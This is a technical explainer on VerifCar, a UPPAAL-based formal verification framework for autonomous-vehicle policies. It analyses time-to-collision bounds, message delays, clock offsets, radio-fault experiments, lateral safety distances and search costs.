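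Turning causes a different error. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, simulated a lorry with a semitrailer cutting in front of a car. An existing two-dimensional TTC, which assumes both vehicles point in the same fixed direction, identified 7 of 15 sideswipe collisions. A version that tracks the headings of the tractor and trailer separately identified 14. VerifCar's TTC also assumes equal headings. This causes no error in the model because the rectangles never rotate, but the measure would need changing before it could be used for lorries on a real road.

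### From one value per state to a pair per scene

Every run has a smallest TTC, which this field calls its worst TTC. Scenario 1 has many runs, so Arcile and colleagues give the worst TTC of the most dangerous run and that of the safest run as a pair. They obtain each number with a different query:

- The first is the smallest k for which EF TTC ≤ k is true, so at least one run gets that close.
- The second is the smallest k for which AF TTC ≤ k is true, so every run does.

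If a scene had three runs whose worst TTCs were 1, 2 and 3 s, the pair would be (1, 3). EF TTC ≤ 1 is true because of the first run alone, and AF TTC ≤ 3 is the first AF query that all three runs satisfy.

UPPAAL answers each query with yes or no, so finding k requires several queries. Arcile and colleagues use bisection, which halves the range of possible values each time. To keep all values whole, Arcile multiplies times and distances by a scale factor. Suppose TTC is in hundredths of a second, the range runs from 0 to 1,000, and the true answer is 103. The search proceeds as follows:

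| Query | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| EF TTC ≤ 500 | Yes | 0–500 |
| EF TTC ≤ 250 | Yes | 0–250 |
| EF TTC ≤ 125 | Yes | 0–125 |
| EF TTC ≤ 62 | No | 62–125 |
| EF TTC ≤ 93 | No | 93–125 |
| EF TTC ≤ 109 | Yes | 93–109 |

Four more queries narrow the range to 102–103, and the answer is 1.03 s. The number of queries is about log₂ of the range's size, so a range ten times as large needs only three or four more.

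Bisection assumes that the query is false at the lower end of the range and true at the upper end, but either assumption can fail. If the range starts at 0 and a collision occurs, the procedure never tests 0 and returns 0.01 s, which looks like a very near miss. The range therefore has to start below zero. If the query is false even at the upper end, no value in the range is correct. For two vehicles that are never on a collision course, the result is infinity.

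UPPAAL's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* also lists an *inf* query, which returns the smallest value of an expression over all reachable states. This query should give the first number of the pair directly. The matching *sup* query cannot replace the second search because it returns the largest TTC in any state, not the largest of the worst values from each run. In their two-page summary of VerifCar, Arcile and colleagues say they still want to improve the computation of numerical indicators.

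The pairs at the extremes have these meanings:

| Worst TTC | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | The two vehicles collide in every run |
| (0, ∞) | They collide in at least one run, and in at least one other they are never on a collision course |
| (∞, ∞) | They are never on a collision course in any run |

A pair contains no probabilities. With (0, ∞), the collision may occur in one run out of a million or in nearly all of them. The pairs for different vehicles also cannot be combined. If A and B have a worst TTC of (1, ∞) and so do B and C, the two near misses may happen in the same run or in different ones.

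### Travel time and arrival order

A policy that made every car stop would have an excellent TTC, so Arcile and colleagues also measure efficiency. They use travel time, defined as the moment when a vehicle leaves the 500 m of road, and find its lowest and highest values, also by bisection. Travel time takes the longest to compute of their indicators. When one full search of the states takes 11 s, finding both bounds takes only about 45 s, because UPPAAL keeps the states in memory and many queries end early. In the notes to VerifCar's source code, Arcile and colleagues recommend a depth-first search, which follows one run to its end before trying the next.

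Travel times alone are not always enough to tell which vehicle arrives first. If B takes between 12.7 and 13.0 s and C between 12.6 and 12.8 s, B may arrive before C in some runs or after C in all of them. Arcile and colleagues define before(x, y), which is true in a state where x has reached the end of the road and y has not, and check EF before(B, C) and EF before(C, B). If both are true, the order varies between runs, and if only one is true, the order is fixed. If both are false, they conclude that the two vehicles always arrive in the same time unit, though both would also be false if neither vehicle ever arrived.

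### Scenario 1 with three message delays

Arcile and colleagues ran Scenario 1, the three-car merge, with working radios and three different ranges of message delay. Travel times and TTCs are in seconds:

| | Delay 40 ms | Delay 30–40 ms (default) | Delay 0–90 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time of A | (13.1, 13.1) | (13.1, 13.2) | (13.0, 13.2) |
| Travel time of B | (12.7, 12.7) | (12.7, 13.0) | (12.7, 13.0) |
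| Travel time of C | (12.8, 12.8) | (12.6, 12.8) | (12.6, 12.8) |
| First of B and C | B | Either | Either |
| Worst TTC, A and B | (2.90, 2.90) | (1.03, 2.90) | (1.03, 2.90) |
| Worst TTC, A and C | (∞, ∞) | (∞, ∞) | (2.80, ∞) |
| Worst TTC, B and C | (∞, ∞) | (1.50, ∞) | (1.50, ∞) |
| Full search | 4 s | 11 s | 53 s |

No vehicles collide in any of the three cases, and A always arrives last. With a fixed delay, every indicator has a single value. In the default case, the worst TTC can fall to 1.03 s for A and B and to 1.50 s for B and C, although in other runs B and C are never on a collision course.

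The value of 2.90 s for A and B probably reflects the starting positions rather than a dangerous manoeuvre. If the cars are 5 m long, the model's first position update shortens the gap from 45 to 43.5 m, and 43.5/15 is exactly 2.90. B then starts to move left, on course to clear A's side before catching up, so the TTC becomes infinite. In the safest runs, the TTC between A and B is therefore lowest at the start.

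Widening the delay range can widen a pair but not narrow it, because every run with delays of 30–40 ms is also possible with delays of 0–90 ms. The results in the table follow this pattern. Anyone who rebuilds the model can use this as a check, since a pair that narrowed would point to an error in the model or the queries.

### How clock offsets decide which messages count

The clock offsets in Scenario 1 fix the lag between one vehicle's decision and another vehicle's next decision. The sender's message always arrives in time if this lag is longer than the maximum delay, and always arrives too late if the lag is shorter than the minimum delay. If the lag is at or between these limits, the message may arrive in time or too late.

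| Message | Lag until the receiver decides | Delay 40 ms | Delay 30–40 ms | Delay 0–90 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | 40 ms | Either | Either | Either |
| B to A | 30 ms | Late | Either | Either |
| A to C | 30 ms | Late | Either | Either |
| B to C | 60 ms | In time | In time | Either |
| C to A | 70 ms | In time | In time | Either |
| A to B | 70 ms | In time | In time | Either |

The number of uncertain messages per cycle rises from one to three to six, which is consistent with search times rising from 4 to 11 to 53 s.

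The table also shows where the near misses come from. With a fixed delay of 40 ms, B's message always arrives too late for A's next decision, and A's always arrives too late for C's. The default case differs only in that these two messages can take exactly 30 ms and arrive just before the decision. The run with a TTC of 1.03 s must therefore include at least one message that arrived earlier than it could have with the fixed delay. Newer information made the scene more dangerous, which is possible because the policy stops at the first acceptable option. A slightly newer intention can therefore make a vehicle choose a different manoeuvre, which need not be safer. Testing only the longest delay, on the assumption that it was the worst case, would have missed both near misses.

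Other offsets would make other messages uncertain. With delays of 30–40 ms and a decision every 100 ms, a message between two given vehicles is uncertain in one direction for 20% of the possible offsets between them. If an engineer chose the offsets of three vehicles at random, about half of the choices would leave no message uncertain, and the scene could unfold in only one way. An engineer who tested one such choice would learn very little about a road where the vehicles' clocks have no fixed relation.

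### Scenario 2: asking for room and taking orders

Scenario 2 uses the same road with a different conflict. A starts at position 0 m in the right lane, driving at 30 m/s. B is 30 m ahead in the left lane at 15 m/s, and C is 40 m ahead in the junction lane at 20 m/s. Each car's goal is to end up in the right lane, so B and C may move in front of the faster A.

Arcile and colleagues compare three policies. In the base policy, from Scenario 1, vehicles announce their intentions but make no requests.

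With negotiation, a vehicle can ask another to wait. If A's preferred trajectory conflicts with that of a slower vehicle that is changing lanes, A first chooses a manoeuvre that avoids the conflict, then broadcasts a request, which the model represents as a true-or-false variable. The slower vehicle first computes a safe trajectory for itself, then pauses its lane change to let A pass if the delay does not spoil its own manoeuvre.

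With roadside control, a unit beside the road collects all the vehicles' intentions twice a second and checks them for conflicts. It chooses the actions that maximise the sum of the vehicles' accelerations and sends them out as orders, which take 50 to 100 ms to arrive. Each vehicle then looks for the acceptable combination of acceleration and lane closest to its orders, instead of starting its search from the highest acceleration and the lane on its route.

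They ran each policy with two sets of clock offsets. In set 1 the clocks of A, B and C start at 70, 30 and 0 ms, and in set 2 at 0, 30 and 70 ms:

| Offsets | Policy | Travel time of A | Travel time of C | Worst TTC, A and B | Worst TTC, A and C | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | Base | (14.6, 14.6) | (13.2, 13.2) | (0.90, 0.90) | (∞, ∞) | 5 s |
| Set 1 | Negotiation | (13.0, 15.9) | (13.2, 13.2) | (0.00, 1.56) | (1.14, ∞) | 379 s |
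| Set 1 | Roadside control | (13.2, 13.3) | (13.8, 13.8) | (1.40, 1.44) | (∞, ∞) | 27 s |
| Set 2 | Base | (14.6, 14.6) | (13.2, 13.2) | (0.95, 0.95) | (∞, ∞) | 3 s |
| Set 2 | Negotiation | (13.0, 13.6) | (13.2, 13.2) | (0.60, ∞) | (1.14, ∞) | 299 s |
| Set 2 | Roadside control | (13.2, 13.4) | (13.8, 13.8) | (1.36, 1.41) | (∞, ∞) | 36 s |

B takes 14.4 s in every case and is never on a collision course with C.

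Under the base policy, A has to brake behind B and always arrives last. No collision occurs, but in every run A and B are at some point less than a second from colliding.

Negotiation allows A to finish up to 1.6 s earlier. But with the first set of offsets, A and B can collide even though every radio works and every message arrives within 40 ms. With the second set they do not collide, although the worst TTC of 0.60 s is still lower than under the base policy. An engineer who tried only the second set would have concluded that negotiation was faster and free of collisions.

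The offsets may matter here because they set the lag between A's decisions and B's, though Arcile and colleagues do not give a reason. In set 1, B decides 40 ms after A, so a request from A that takes the full 40 ms can arrive just too late for B's next decision. In set 2, the lag is 70 ms, so the request always arrives in time. The lags between the other vehicles also differ between the sets, so only the counterexample could confirm that a late request causes the crash.

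Under negotiation in set 1, C always arrives before B, while A can arrive before or after either of them. To find out whether A ever arrives between the two, Arcile and colleagues use an extra query, before(C, A) --> before(B, A). The arrow is UPPAAL's leads-to operator, which means that whenever the left side holds, the right side must eventually hold. The property is false, and the checker returns runs in which A finishes after C but before B.

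The function update() does not remove vehicles that overlap, so both drive on after a collision. The travel times for this case, 13.0 to 15.9 s, can therefore include times from runs in which A drove through B. An engineer could exclude these runs by adding a variable that becomes true at the first collision and counting only the arrivals for which it is still false.

Roadside control gives the most even results. A arrives first in every run, and the worst TTC of A and B stays between 1.36 and 1.44 s across both sets of offsets, but C's travel time increases by 0.6 s. In set 1, the three travel times total 42.2 s under the base policy, at most 41.5 s under roadside control, and between 40.6 and 43.5 s under negotiation. Arcile and colleagues obtained these figures with the roadside unit and all radios working, and did not inject faults into either form of cooperation.

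### Choosing a baseline for a fault test

Near misses and even collisions occur without any fault, so a fault experiment needs a fault-free run of the same scene for comparison. If a vehicle with a broken radio came within 1.03 s of another in Scenario 1, this would not show that the fault did harm, since A and B can come that close with working radios. The comparison should cover both numbers of the pair, because a fault that changed (1.03, 2.90) to (1.03, 1.03) would leave the most dangerous run unchanged but remove all the safer ones.

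The baseline must also use the same offsets as the fault test, and more than one set of offsets is needed. If an engineer tested negotiation without a fault in set 2 and with a broken radio in set 1, a collision would appear only in the second test. The engineer might then blame the radio for a crash that the policy can cause by itself.

For a scene such as Scenario 1, testing many offsets is quick. Searching 20 sets of offsets, each with and without a fault, means 40 searches of about 11 s, or just over seven minutes in total. The same 40 searches for negotiation in Scenario 2, at about 379 s each, would take more than four hours. An engineer can also let each automaton start from any allowed clock value, so that a single search covers all the offsets. With ten possible values for each of three vehicles, the model has 1,000 starting points, and a counterexample shows which of them leads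 to the crash.

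## When one vehicle cannot send or receive

Arcile and colleagues inject four radio faults into Scenario 1, the three-car merge. They disable car A's receiver, A's sender, B's receiver or B's sender, one at a time and for the whole run. Starting positions, clock offsets and message delays are the same as in the default case, so any change in the results comes from the fault.

The sensors keep working in all four experiments, so the vehicles lose only each other's intentions. When all three radios work, the vehicles exchange six intentions per cycle, because each vehicle sends its intention to the other two. Each fault removes two of the six.

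The group had already injected faults into an earlier UPPAAL model, which it presented at a conference in 2017. In the abstract, Arcile and colleagues mention "various kinds of injected faults" without naming them. VerifCar keeps the general concepts of that model but uses entirely different automata, so results from one model do not carry over to the other.

### Results of the four faults

Travel times and worst TTCs are in seconds, and the lateral safety distance has its default value of 0.5 m:

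| | No fault | A cannot receive | B cannot receive | A cannot send | B cannot send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing intentions | None | A lacks those of B and C | B lacks those of A and C | B and C lack that of A | A and C lack that of B |
| Arrival order | B and C in either order, then A | C, B, A | B and C in either order, then A | B, A, C | B and C in either order, then A |
| Travel time of A | (13.1, 13.2) | (13.3, 13.3) | (13.3, 13.3) | (13.3, 13.3) | (13.4, 13.4) |
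| Travel time of B | (12.7, 13.0) | (13.0, 13.0) | (12.7, 12.9) | (12.7, 12.7) | (12.7, 13.1) |
| Travel time of C | (12.6, 12.8) | (12.6, 12.6) | (12.6, 13.0) | (13.5, 13.5) | (12.6, 12.8) |
| Worst TTC, A and B | (1.03, 2.90) | (3.00, 3.00) | (0.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.00) | (0.30, 0.30) |
| Worst TTC, A and C | (∞, ∞) | (∞, ∞) | (2.86, ∞) | (2.06, 2.06) | (∞, ∞) |
| Worst TTC, B and C | (1.50, ∞) | (1.50, 1.50) | (0.15, ∞) | (∞, ∞) | (0.00, ∞) |
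| Full search | 11 s | 5 s | 10 s | 6 s | 12 s |

Three of the four faults cause a collision. A and B collide in every run if B cannot receive or A cannot send, and B and C collide in some runs if B cannot send. If A cannot receive, no vehicles collide, and A and B stay further from a collision than they do without a fault.

Arcile and colleagues suggest a cause for only one of these results, the crash when B cannot receive. The other explanations below are inferences from the table and the policy's rules. UPPAAL's counterexamples could confirm or refute them.

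### What the policy assumes about a silent vehicle

In the code that Arcile prints, each vehicle stores the last intention it received from every other vehicle, and communicate() overwrites it when a message arrives. If no message ever arrives, the policy reads the initial value like any other. A silent neighbour then appears to have a fixed plan, presumably to stay in its lane. Arcile's thesis accordingly describes the affected information as imperceptible or distorted, while the article says only that it is imperceptible.

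The results could therefore depend on an initial value unrelated to traffic. Anyone repeating the experiments should check which lane and waiting time the model assigns to a vehicle before its first message.

A radio that fails in the middle of a run can leave the other vehicle with an outdated message. Suppose A announces that it will move left in two seconds, and then its sender fails. B keeps the message and, unless the policy counts down the two seconds, will expect the move to be two seconds away at every later decision, even while A is changing lanes. The four experiments do not cover this case because their faults begin at the start of the run.

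### Why A and B collide

Under both faults that make A and B collide in every run, B does not receive A's intention. In the other two experiments, B receives it, and A and B never collide. The missing information is therefore the most likely cause of the collisions. Arcile and colleagues similarly write that B may lack information about the others' intentions while overtaking.

B's first decision cannot be the cause, because B makes it at 70 ms, before A has sent any message. The loss first makes a difference at 170 ms, when B makes its second decision.

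The policy's rules suggest how the crash could happen. Because A's search considers acceleration before lane, if C's planned merge blocks the right lane ahead, A will move left at 3 m/s² if it can and otherwise stay in the right lane at 2 m/s². A largely ignores vehicles behind it, such as B, which is approaching in the left lane.

With working radios, A could announce the lane change up to 5 s ahead. Without that message, B can react only once A has begun to drift. Suppose A is then driving at 30 m/s and B at 40 m/s, speeds they would reach after about three and a half seconds if little slowed them down. Two cars 2 m wide in the middle of neighbouring 3.5 m lanes are 1.5 m apart, and A closes this gap in 1.5 s. Even if B brakes at 5 m/s² as soon as A begins to drift, it still gains 9 m on A in that time, so the cars touch if B starts less than 9 m behind.

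The crash is hard to detect from travel times. Every travel time in the two columns with (0.00, 0.00) comes from a run in which A and B have driven through each other. Yet when B cannot receive, B and C take about as long as they do without a fault, and Arcile and colleagues describe the behaviour as close to the default case.

The TTCs of the other pairs have the same problem. The TTC of 0.15 s for B and C may occur only after B has hit A, in a part of the run that could not happen on a road. A variable that records the first collision, as suggested for Scenario 2, would show whether each TTC occurs before or after that collision.

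When A cannot send, C is delayed the most. C takes 13.5 s, compared with at most 12.8 s without a fault, and arrives last instead of ahead of A. A is delayed by only 0.1 to 0.2 s. C apparently merges behind A because it does not receive A's plans. Merging there also means that C is never on a collision course with B, whereas without a fault the two can come within 1.50 s of a crash.

### Why a dead receiver can help

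When A cannot receive, the TTC of A and B does not fall below its starting value of 3.00 s in any run. With working radios, it can fall to 1.03 s.

The dead receiver probably removes the near miss because it stops A from reacting to B's messages. In the default case, the near miss requires a message from B to A, or from A to C, to arrive after exactly 30 ms, just in time for the next decision. With A's receiver dead, A's message can still reach C after 30 ms, but no near miss follows. The early message from B to A therefore seems necessary for the near miss.

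New information can do harm if only one vehicle has it. Suppose A receives B's latest intention and changes its plan in response. A's new intention takes 30 to 40 ms to reach B, and B makes its next decision 70 ms after A's. Until then, B drives as if A were still following its old plan. If A cannot receive B's messages, it is less likely to change its plan, so B's prediction of A is more likely to stay correct.

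Turning off A's receiver makes A safer but increases the risk to B and C. Without the fault, B and C have a worst TTC of (1.50, ∞), so in some runs they are never on a collision course. With the fault, their worst TTC is (1.50, 1.50), so every run contains the near miss. Testing only A would have shown an improvement.

The 3.00 s TTC with A's receiver dead also suggests that the baseline's 2.90 s arises later in the run rather than from the opening positions, unless the two models differ in some other way. A first decides at 100 ms, so its receiver cannot affect any vehicle's position before the update at 200 ms. If the first position update had already lowered the TTC to 2.90 s in the baseline, it would have done so with a dead receiver too.

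### Why B and C collide

B and C approach the right lane from opposite sides, B from the left lane and C from the junction lane. If nothing slows them down, they reach the merging stretch almost side by side. When B cannot send, C can detect B's position but does not receive B's plan to move right. If C assumes that B will stay in the left lane, the right lane looks free.

B does receive C's intention and could give way. But the policy makes a vehicle yield mainly to those in front, and when two vehicles are almost level, a small change decides which one is in front. That may be why B and C collide in some runs and are never on a collision course in others. C's message to B and A's message to C can still arrive before or after the receiver decides, and their timing could cause such a change.

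A and B also come within 0.30 s of a collision in every run. A's ignorance of B's intention does not seem to explain this by itself, because A lacks the same information when its own receiver is dead, and then the worst TTC is 3.00 s. The two experiments differ in that, when B's sender is dead, C also lacks B's intention and A still receives C's. Perhaps C then merges when it would otherwise have waited, and A's reaction to C brings A close to B.

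### Increasing the lateral safety distance

Arcile and colleagues raise the lateral safety distance from 0.5 to 1 m to make B more careful when it overtakes. All vehicles in their experiments share one policy, so the new distance presumably also applies to A and C. One collision remains, and they find by bisection that 1.6 m is enough to prevent it. The last column shows the total travel time of the three cars. Where it gives a range, the real totals lie within it but may not reach either end.

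| Fault | Distance | Worst TTC, A and B | Worst TTC, A and C | Worst TTC, B and C | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cannot receive | 0.5 m | (3.00, 3.00) | (∞, ∞) | (1.50, 1.50) | 38.9 s |
| A cannot receive | 1 m | (3.00, 3.00) | (∞, ∞) | (1.50, 1.50) | 39.0 s |
| B cannot receive | 0.5 m | (0.00, 0.00) | (2.86, ∞) | (0.15, ∞) | 38.6–39.2 s |
| B cannot receive | 1 m | (2.80, 2.80) | (5.04, ∞) | (0.40, 1.35) | 38.6–39.2 s |
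| A cannot send | 0.5 m | (0.00, 0.00) | (2.06, 2.06) | (∞, ∞) | 39.5 s |
| A cannot send | 1 m | (2.80, 2.80) | (2.06, 2.06) | (∞, ∞) | 39.5 s |
| B cannot send | 0.5 m | (0.30, 0.30) | (∞, ∞) | (0.00, ∞) | 38.7–39.3 s |
| B cannot send | 1 m | (2.09, 3.00) | (∞, ∞) | (0.00, ∞) | 38.7–39.3 s |
| B cannot send | 1.6 m | (1.50, 1.50) | (2.22, 2.22) | (4.30, 4.30) | 39.5 s |

Changing the distance to 1 m prevents both collisions between A and B without delaying any car. When A cannot receive, the change delays A by 0.1 s without any improvement.

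With B's receiver off, the repaired policy avoids a crash but remains dangerous, because B and C can come within 0.40 s of colliding. If one is following the other at that point, braking at 5 m/s² can prevent a collision only if the closing speed is 4 m/s or less.

When B cannot send, 1 m is not enough to stop B and C from colliding in some runs, though A and B stay at least 2.09 s from a collision. At 1.6 m no vehicles collide, and the arrival order changes to A, B, C. Neither B nor C overtakes A, which starts as the slowest of the three.

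### Why it takes 1.6 m

The geometry of the road suggests why the threshold lies at 1.6 m, though Arcile and colleagues do not explain it. If the cars are 2 m wide, those in the middle of neighbouring lanes are 1.5 m apart, as in the example of A drifting towards B. If C expects B to stay in the left lane, C can merge into the right lane beside it as long as the required distance is 1.5 m or less. The next step on the model's lateral grid is 1.6 m. From that value on, any car alongside in the next lane counts as a conflict, so C has to wait.

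The same rule would explain why nobody overtakes A. B cannot pass A in the left lane, and C cannot pass it in the junction lane, because each would be 1.5 m from A. On this reading, the repair works by forbidding cars to drive side by side in neighbouring lanes, and C still doesn't know what B intends to do.

An engineer could easily test this explanation by widening the lanes to 3.75 m and leaving the cars as they are. The gap between neighbouring cars would then be 1.75 m, and the threshold should move to 1.8 m. If it stayed at 1.6 m, the cause would have to be something else.

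A larger distance is a poor remedy for this fault because C mispredicts which lane B will use. Keeping further away from B's expected path helps only if the distance also covers the next lane. A more direct repair would change the prediction so that C allows for a move to the right by any vehicle from which it has received no message.

### What the repair costs

Arcile and colleagues write that the 1.6 m distance leads to "the worst overall efficiency in our results". Within Scenario 1, it only ties for worst. The three travel times add up to 39.5 s, the same total as when A cannot send, with either distance. When A cannot send, the last car arrives at 13.5 s, later than the 13.4 s at 1.6 m.

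The totals are equal, but the delay is distributed differently among the cars. Across all Scenario 1 experiments, including those with other message delays, the shortest travel times are 13.0 s for A, 12.7 s for B and 12.6 s for C, close to what each car would need on an empty road. Compared with these times, A loses nothing with the 1.6 m distance, B loses 0.4 s and C loses 0.8 s. When A cannot send, A loses 0.3 s, B loses nothing and C loses 0.9 s.

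Arcile and colleagues also describe a great loss of efficiency. The total time rises by 0.2 to 0.8 s, or at most about 2%, compared with the same fault at 0.5 m. However, the scenario understates the potential loss because A can speed up to 40 m/s within seven seconds and then no longer holds anyone up. A car that could drive at 40 m/s loses 15 s on every kilometre behind a lorry that stays at 25 m/s. If the policy never lets the car pass, this loss continues for as long as the lorry is ahead.

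### A larger distance is not always safer

Several TTCs in the table get shorter as the lateral safety distance grows. When B cannot receive, B and C are never on a collision course in some runs at 0.5 m, but at 1 m their TTC drops to 1.35 s or less in every run. When B cannot send, the lowest TTC of A and B rises from 0.30 to 2.09 s at 1 m, then falls to 1.50 s at 1.6 m. A and C go from never being on a collision course to a lowest TTC of 2.22 s.

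A likely reason is that the distance changes which manoeuvre the policy chooses. A car that is no longer allowed to pass A has to brake or merge behind it, so it risks a rear-end collision instead of a side-to-side one. A stricter rule can also make the policy skip a fairly safe option and accept a less safe one later in its search.

The 1.6 m came from a bisection search, which relies on the answer changing only once over the range. This always holds for a query such as EF TTC ≤ k, because a run that comes within 2 s of a collision also comes within 3 s. It need not hold for the lateral safety distance. Even if 1.5 m fails and 1.6 m works, 1.2 m might still work and 1.8 m might fail.

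Suppose an engineer searches between 1 and 2 m in steps of 0.1 m. Bisection would test 1.5 m, which fails, then 1.7 m and 1.6 m, which both work. It would then return 1.6 m as the smallest safe distance without testing 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8 or 1.9 m. A distance of 1.6 m is certainly free of collisions, but a shorter distance may be too.

A full search of these models takes at most 12 s, so testing all 16 distances from 0.5 to 2 m would take just over three minutes for one fault, and about a quarter of an hour for all four faults and the fault-free case. The results would show whether the TTCs change gradually or jump from one distance to the next. If they jump, a distance just above the threshold offers little protection against small errors in the model.

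### Finding one policy for all conditions

In their summary of VerifCar, Arcile and colleagues say that it could be used to "detect and thwart" weaknesses in a policy. The experiments support the claim about detection well, since three short searches found three kinds of crash. Their support for thwarting is weaker because each distance remedied a particular fault, and a vehicle has to use one policy whether or not the radios around it work, unless it can tell which have failed.

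The article tests 1.6 m only when B cannot send, and it tests neither 1 m nor 1.6 m without a fault. The 1.6 m distance might therefore cause a new collision when A's sender fails, or even when every radio works. Covering both distances under all conditions would require five more searches, one for each distance without a fault and three for 1.6 m with the other faults. Together they should take about a minute. Arcile and colleagues have published the UPPAAL models and queries, sorted by the article's tables, so anyone can run these cases after changing a parameter.

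Arcile and colleagues also report no faults in C, although C has the hardest manoeuvre and must merge before its lane ends. Each of the six links between vehicles is missing in at least one of the four experiments, but C never loses both of its incoming or both of its outgoing links. A vehicle can also lose its sender and receiver together, for example if its antenna breaks. With three vehicles and three possible radio faults in each, there are nine cases with a single faulty vehicle, of which they tested four. All four use the same clock offsets, and in Scenario 2 changing the offsets was enough to make a collision disappear.

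A vehicle could apply the 1.6 m distance only to a neighbour that has gone silent and keep 0.5 m for everyone else. With a decision every 100 ms and delays of 30 to 40 ms, consecutive messages from the same sender arrive 90 to 110 ms apart. A receiver may therefore get no message from B between two of its own decisions, but this cannot happen twice in a row while B's radio works. After two consecutive intervals without a message, the vehicle could treat B as silent. In the model, this needs only a small counter for each link and no new clocks.

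If a vehicle stops receiving messages from all its neighbours at once, its own receiver has probably failed, and it should drive more cautiously around all of them. A failed sender is harder for the vehicle to detect, because it still receives messages. Its neighbours have to react, or report that they no longer receive its messages. A rule for switching between the two distances would need the same tests as the fixed distances. It would also need runs in which a radio fails midway or loses only a few messages, because a vehicle that keeps switching might start a lane change and then abort it.

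## Larger scenes and faster searches

Each radio-fault search in Scenario 1 took at most 12 s, so testing a few more faults would take very little time. But testing radio failures at any moment, alone or in pairs, would require thousands of searches, and a single search of some scenes takes hours.

### What makes one search slow

Arcile and colleagues measured how the time for one full search depends on the model's settings. They used Scenario 1 and the version of Scenario 2 in which vehicles negotiate:

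| Change to the default settings | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 with negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 s | 6.3 min |
| Positions rounded 20 times more finely | 11 s | 20.6 min |
| Acceleration in steps of 0.2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² | 17 s | 18.2 min |
| Road of 1,000 m instead of 500 m | 18 s | – |
| Position updates at 20 Hz instead of 10 Hz | 16 s | 19.0 min |
| Decisions at 20 Hz instead of 10 Hz | 45 s | 500.3 min |

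Decisions at 20 Hz also require position updates at 20 Hz or more. Doubling the decision rate makes the search four times as long in Scenario 1 and 79 times as long in Scenario 2, where it takes more than eight hours. The extra updates alone account for only a factor of three in Scenario 2. Most of the rest probably comes from the extra messages, which create more orderings.

Arcile and colleagues describe the effect of both rates as exponential, especially in scenes with many possible orderings. Their figures for Scenario 1 show slower growth. Search time rises roughly in proportion to the position update rate, from 11 s at the default 10 Hz to 90 s at 100 Hz.

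Part of the increase in the 20 Hz results may come from a change in clock offsets that the article does not mention. By default, one vehicle in each scenario starts with its clock at 70 ms, but a vehicle that decides every 50 ms cannot start there because the model would stop at once. Arcile and colleagues must therefore have changed the offsets too, and offsets affect how many messages have an uncertain order.

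### More vehicles or more orderings

Arcile and colleagues also added vehicles at random positions and speeds. They tried a few placements for each number of vehicles and recorded the fastest and slowest search:

| Vehicles in total | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 with negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 s | 379 s |
| 4 | 13–17 s | 347–817 s |
| 5 | 24–50 s | 505–1,798 s |
| 6 | 30–151 s | – |
| 7 | 40–142 s | – |
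| 8 | 52–167 s | – |

The fastest search times in Scenario 1 grow by about 8 s per vehicle, but the slowest times do not follow this pattern. One scene with eight vehicles took 52 s, while one with six took 151 s. With message delays ranging from 0 to 90 ms, Scenario 1 took 53 s with only three vehicles. In Scenario 2, adding a fourth vehicle shortened the search in one case, perhaps because it left the others fewer manoeuvres to choose from.

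The number of orderings that lead to different manoeuvres therefore matters more than the number of vehicles. In the default Scenario 1, three messages per decision cycle have an uncertain order, which allows up to 2³⁹⁰ (about 10¹¹⁷) sequences over the scene's 130 cycles. UPPAAL can still finish in 11 s because most of these sequences lead to the same states. If a vehicle makes the same choice with or without the latest message, the two runs soon become identical and the search continues with only one of them.

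A radio that never works can reduce the number of possible event orderings, which may be why the search took only 5 s when A could not receive messages. An optional fault adds orderings, because each message can then be lost as well as arrive early or late.

### How the number of checks grows

In Scenario 1, three vehicles have a sender and a receiver each, so six parts can fail. If f of m parts fail for good, and each failure can begin in any of T cycles, the number of cases is

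(m choose f) × Tᶠ.

The table below applies this to m = 6 and T = 130, with one search for each case. A part that fails and later recovers has 130 × 131 / 2 = 8,515 possible pairs of first and last faulty cycles. The last column is for Scenario 2 with negotiation, assuming the same number of cases.

| Faults | Searches | Time at 11 s each | Time at 379 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part dead from the start | 6 | 1 minute | 38 minutes |
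| Two parts dead from the start | 15 | 3 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| One part fails in any cycle | 780 | 2.4 hours | 3.4 days |
| One part fails in any cycle and may recover | 51,090 | 6.5 days | 224 days |
| Two parts fail, each in any cycle | 253,500 | 32 days | 3 years |

These figures cover a single set of clock offsets. More vehicles also mean more senders and receivers. Eight vehicles have 16, which form 120 pairs instead of 15.

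An optional transition can reduce the work by including all start times in one search. The search explores the fault-free run once and branches off wherever the part might fail. On average, half of the run remains after the failure, so the worst case for one part takes as much work as about 66 full searches instead of 130. The saving is larger if runs with different start times become identical, for example because the lost messages would not have changed any decision. However, UPPAAL has to keep the states of all branches in memory.

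### Replaying counterexamples in a simulator

A coarser model is faster to search, but rounding may create collisions that would not happen on a road. Arcile's thesis therefore combines UPPAAL with GAMA, a simulator for systems of many agents. The method has four steps:

1. Simulations produce data, from which an expert forms a hypothesis, such as "all vehicles are safe at all times".
2. The model checker tests the hypothesis on every run of a coarser model.
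3. If the checker finds a counterexample, the simulator replays it to see whether rounding was the cause.
4. A confirmed counterexample is added to the data, and the expert forms a new hypothesis.

Arcile's case study applies this to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration according to its own speed v, the gap s to the car in front and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

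s\* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

The car speeds up towards its cruising speed v₀ and brakes when the gap is too short compared with the desired gap s\*. Arcile uses v₀ = 30 m/s, a maximum acceleration a of 5 m/s², a desired braking limit b of 3 m/s², a minimum gap s₀ of 2 m and a reaction time T of 0.7 s. UPPAAL has no power or square root functions, so Arcile wrote them using whole numbers.

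The case study examines which conditions are necessary for a car to get into danger, whether there are runs in which it is always safe, and whether it can stop without braking harder than a given threshold.

The third question arises because IDM does not limit how hard a car brakes. In one of Arcile's scenes, three 5 m cars start 50 m apart at 30, 25 and 20 m/s, with the fastest at the back. For the rear car, s is 45 m and s\* is 42.4 m, so the formula gives an initial acceleration of −4.4 m/s², which is harder braking than the desired 3 m/s².

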